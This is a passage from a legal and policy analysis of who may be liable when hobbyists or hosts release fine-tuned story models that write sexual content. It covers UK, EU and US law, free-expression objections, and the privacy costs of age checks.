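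Even a hobbyist who crossed the threshold would have no duty to restore refusals or remove erotica. The main duties would be to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training text. The summary might help authors whose stories end up in these models, but it would not protect readers. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users.

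### Could a maker or host be liable?

British law now has an offence aimed at people who make certain models, but only models that generate images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply anything designed to create child sexual abuse images, including programs, files and online services, with up to five years in prison. The section had not come into force by July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) lists a similar offence for programs that generate intimate images. No matching offence covers a model adapted to write about the abuse of children.

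A prosecutor might try the older obscenity law instead. A 1964 amendment extends it to things intended for making obscene articles, such as photographic negatives. A prosecutor could use that argument against someone who fine-tuned a model specifically to write about child abuse and sold it. The argument would be much weaker against the maker of a general story model, because the user decides what the model writes, whereas a negative always produces the same picture. Nobody seems to have tested this in court.

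Hosts usually aren't liable for illegal material until they learn of it. The new British offence doesn't apply to a host that didn't know about an illegal image generator and promptly removes it on finding out. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for illegal content of all kinds and forbids governments from making hosts monitor everything. Sites where users share content have further duties in Britain, and Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stricter ones in November.

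In the United States, a law known as Section 230 protects websites from most civil claims over what their users post, but not from federal criminal charges. Arthur was convicted partly over stories other people wrote, but he had uploaded them himself and could read what they described. Staff at a model hub would have to run a model to find out what it writes. A company that rents out a model may have less protection from civil claims than a hub, because its own computers produce the text.

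Most of these laws therefore pose little risk to a hobbyist who trains a story model on fiction about adults, gives it away and never sees what people write with it. Such a hobbyist is more likely to face a copyright claim.

### Free expression and privacy

Techdirt objects to punishing purely written fiction when nobody took part and nobody had to read it. There is only weak evidence for the usual reply, that such fiction might encourage abuse, and even weaker evidence when only the writer sees the text. That argument better supports punishing people who send such text to a child or use it to encourage someone to commit abuse.

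Law and Sexuality's *Text chat can be obscene* (2012) warned that after *R v GS*, anyone who discussed a sexual fantasy online might be committing a crime. The appeal judges had considered private messages and said that the only reader might be a young child. That is a good reason not to exempt all private messages, but it doesn't apply to a person alone with a program. The prosecution must also prove that the text would corrupt its reader, which gives some protection to two adults who share a fantasy.

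Novelists complain, more practically, that prosecutions could easily lead cautious writers to avoid the subject altogether. Godbout won his case and Mastrosa lost hers, but both faced criminal charges over a book. Courts try to limit this deterrent effect by considering literary merit, which helps a published novelist more than someone role-playing with a chatbot, whose text may have no ending, little plot and no reader who could testify to its value.

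Critics have called the new power in the British plans both too broad and too narrow. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reports concern that ministers could use it to amend any part of the Act in relation to illegal AI content. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers justify the power by pointing to the Act's uneven treatment of similar services. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron complains that the power is too narrow. It doesn't define a chatbot and covers only illegal content, so a service could still generate lawful erotica for a 13-year-old.

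Closing that gap would require age checks, which create a privacy problem. A company that checks identity documents could link a person's name to their sexual fantasies, and several companion apps have already leaked private chats. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) lists privacy, excessive age checks and the removal of lawful content among the complaints about the existing Act. In the Texas case, the Supreme Court accepted age checks as a modest burden on adults. That view is easier to accept if the company doing the check keeps only a yes-or-no answer and never sees the chats.

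Some adults will avoid the checks by moving to a model at home, where the law has much less effect.
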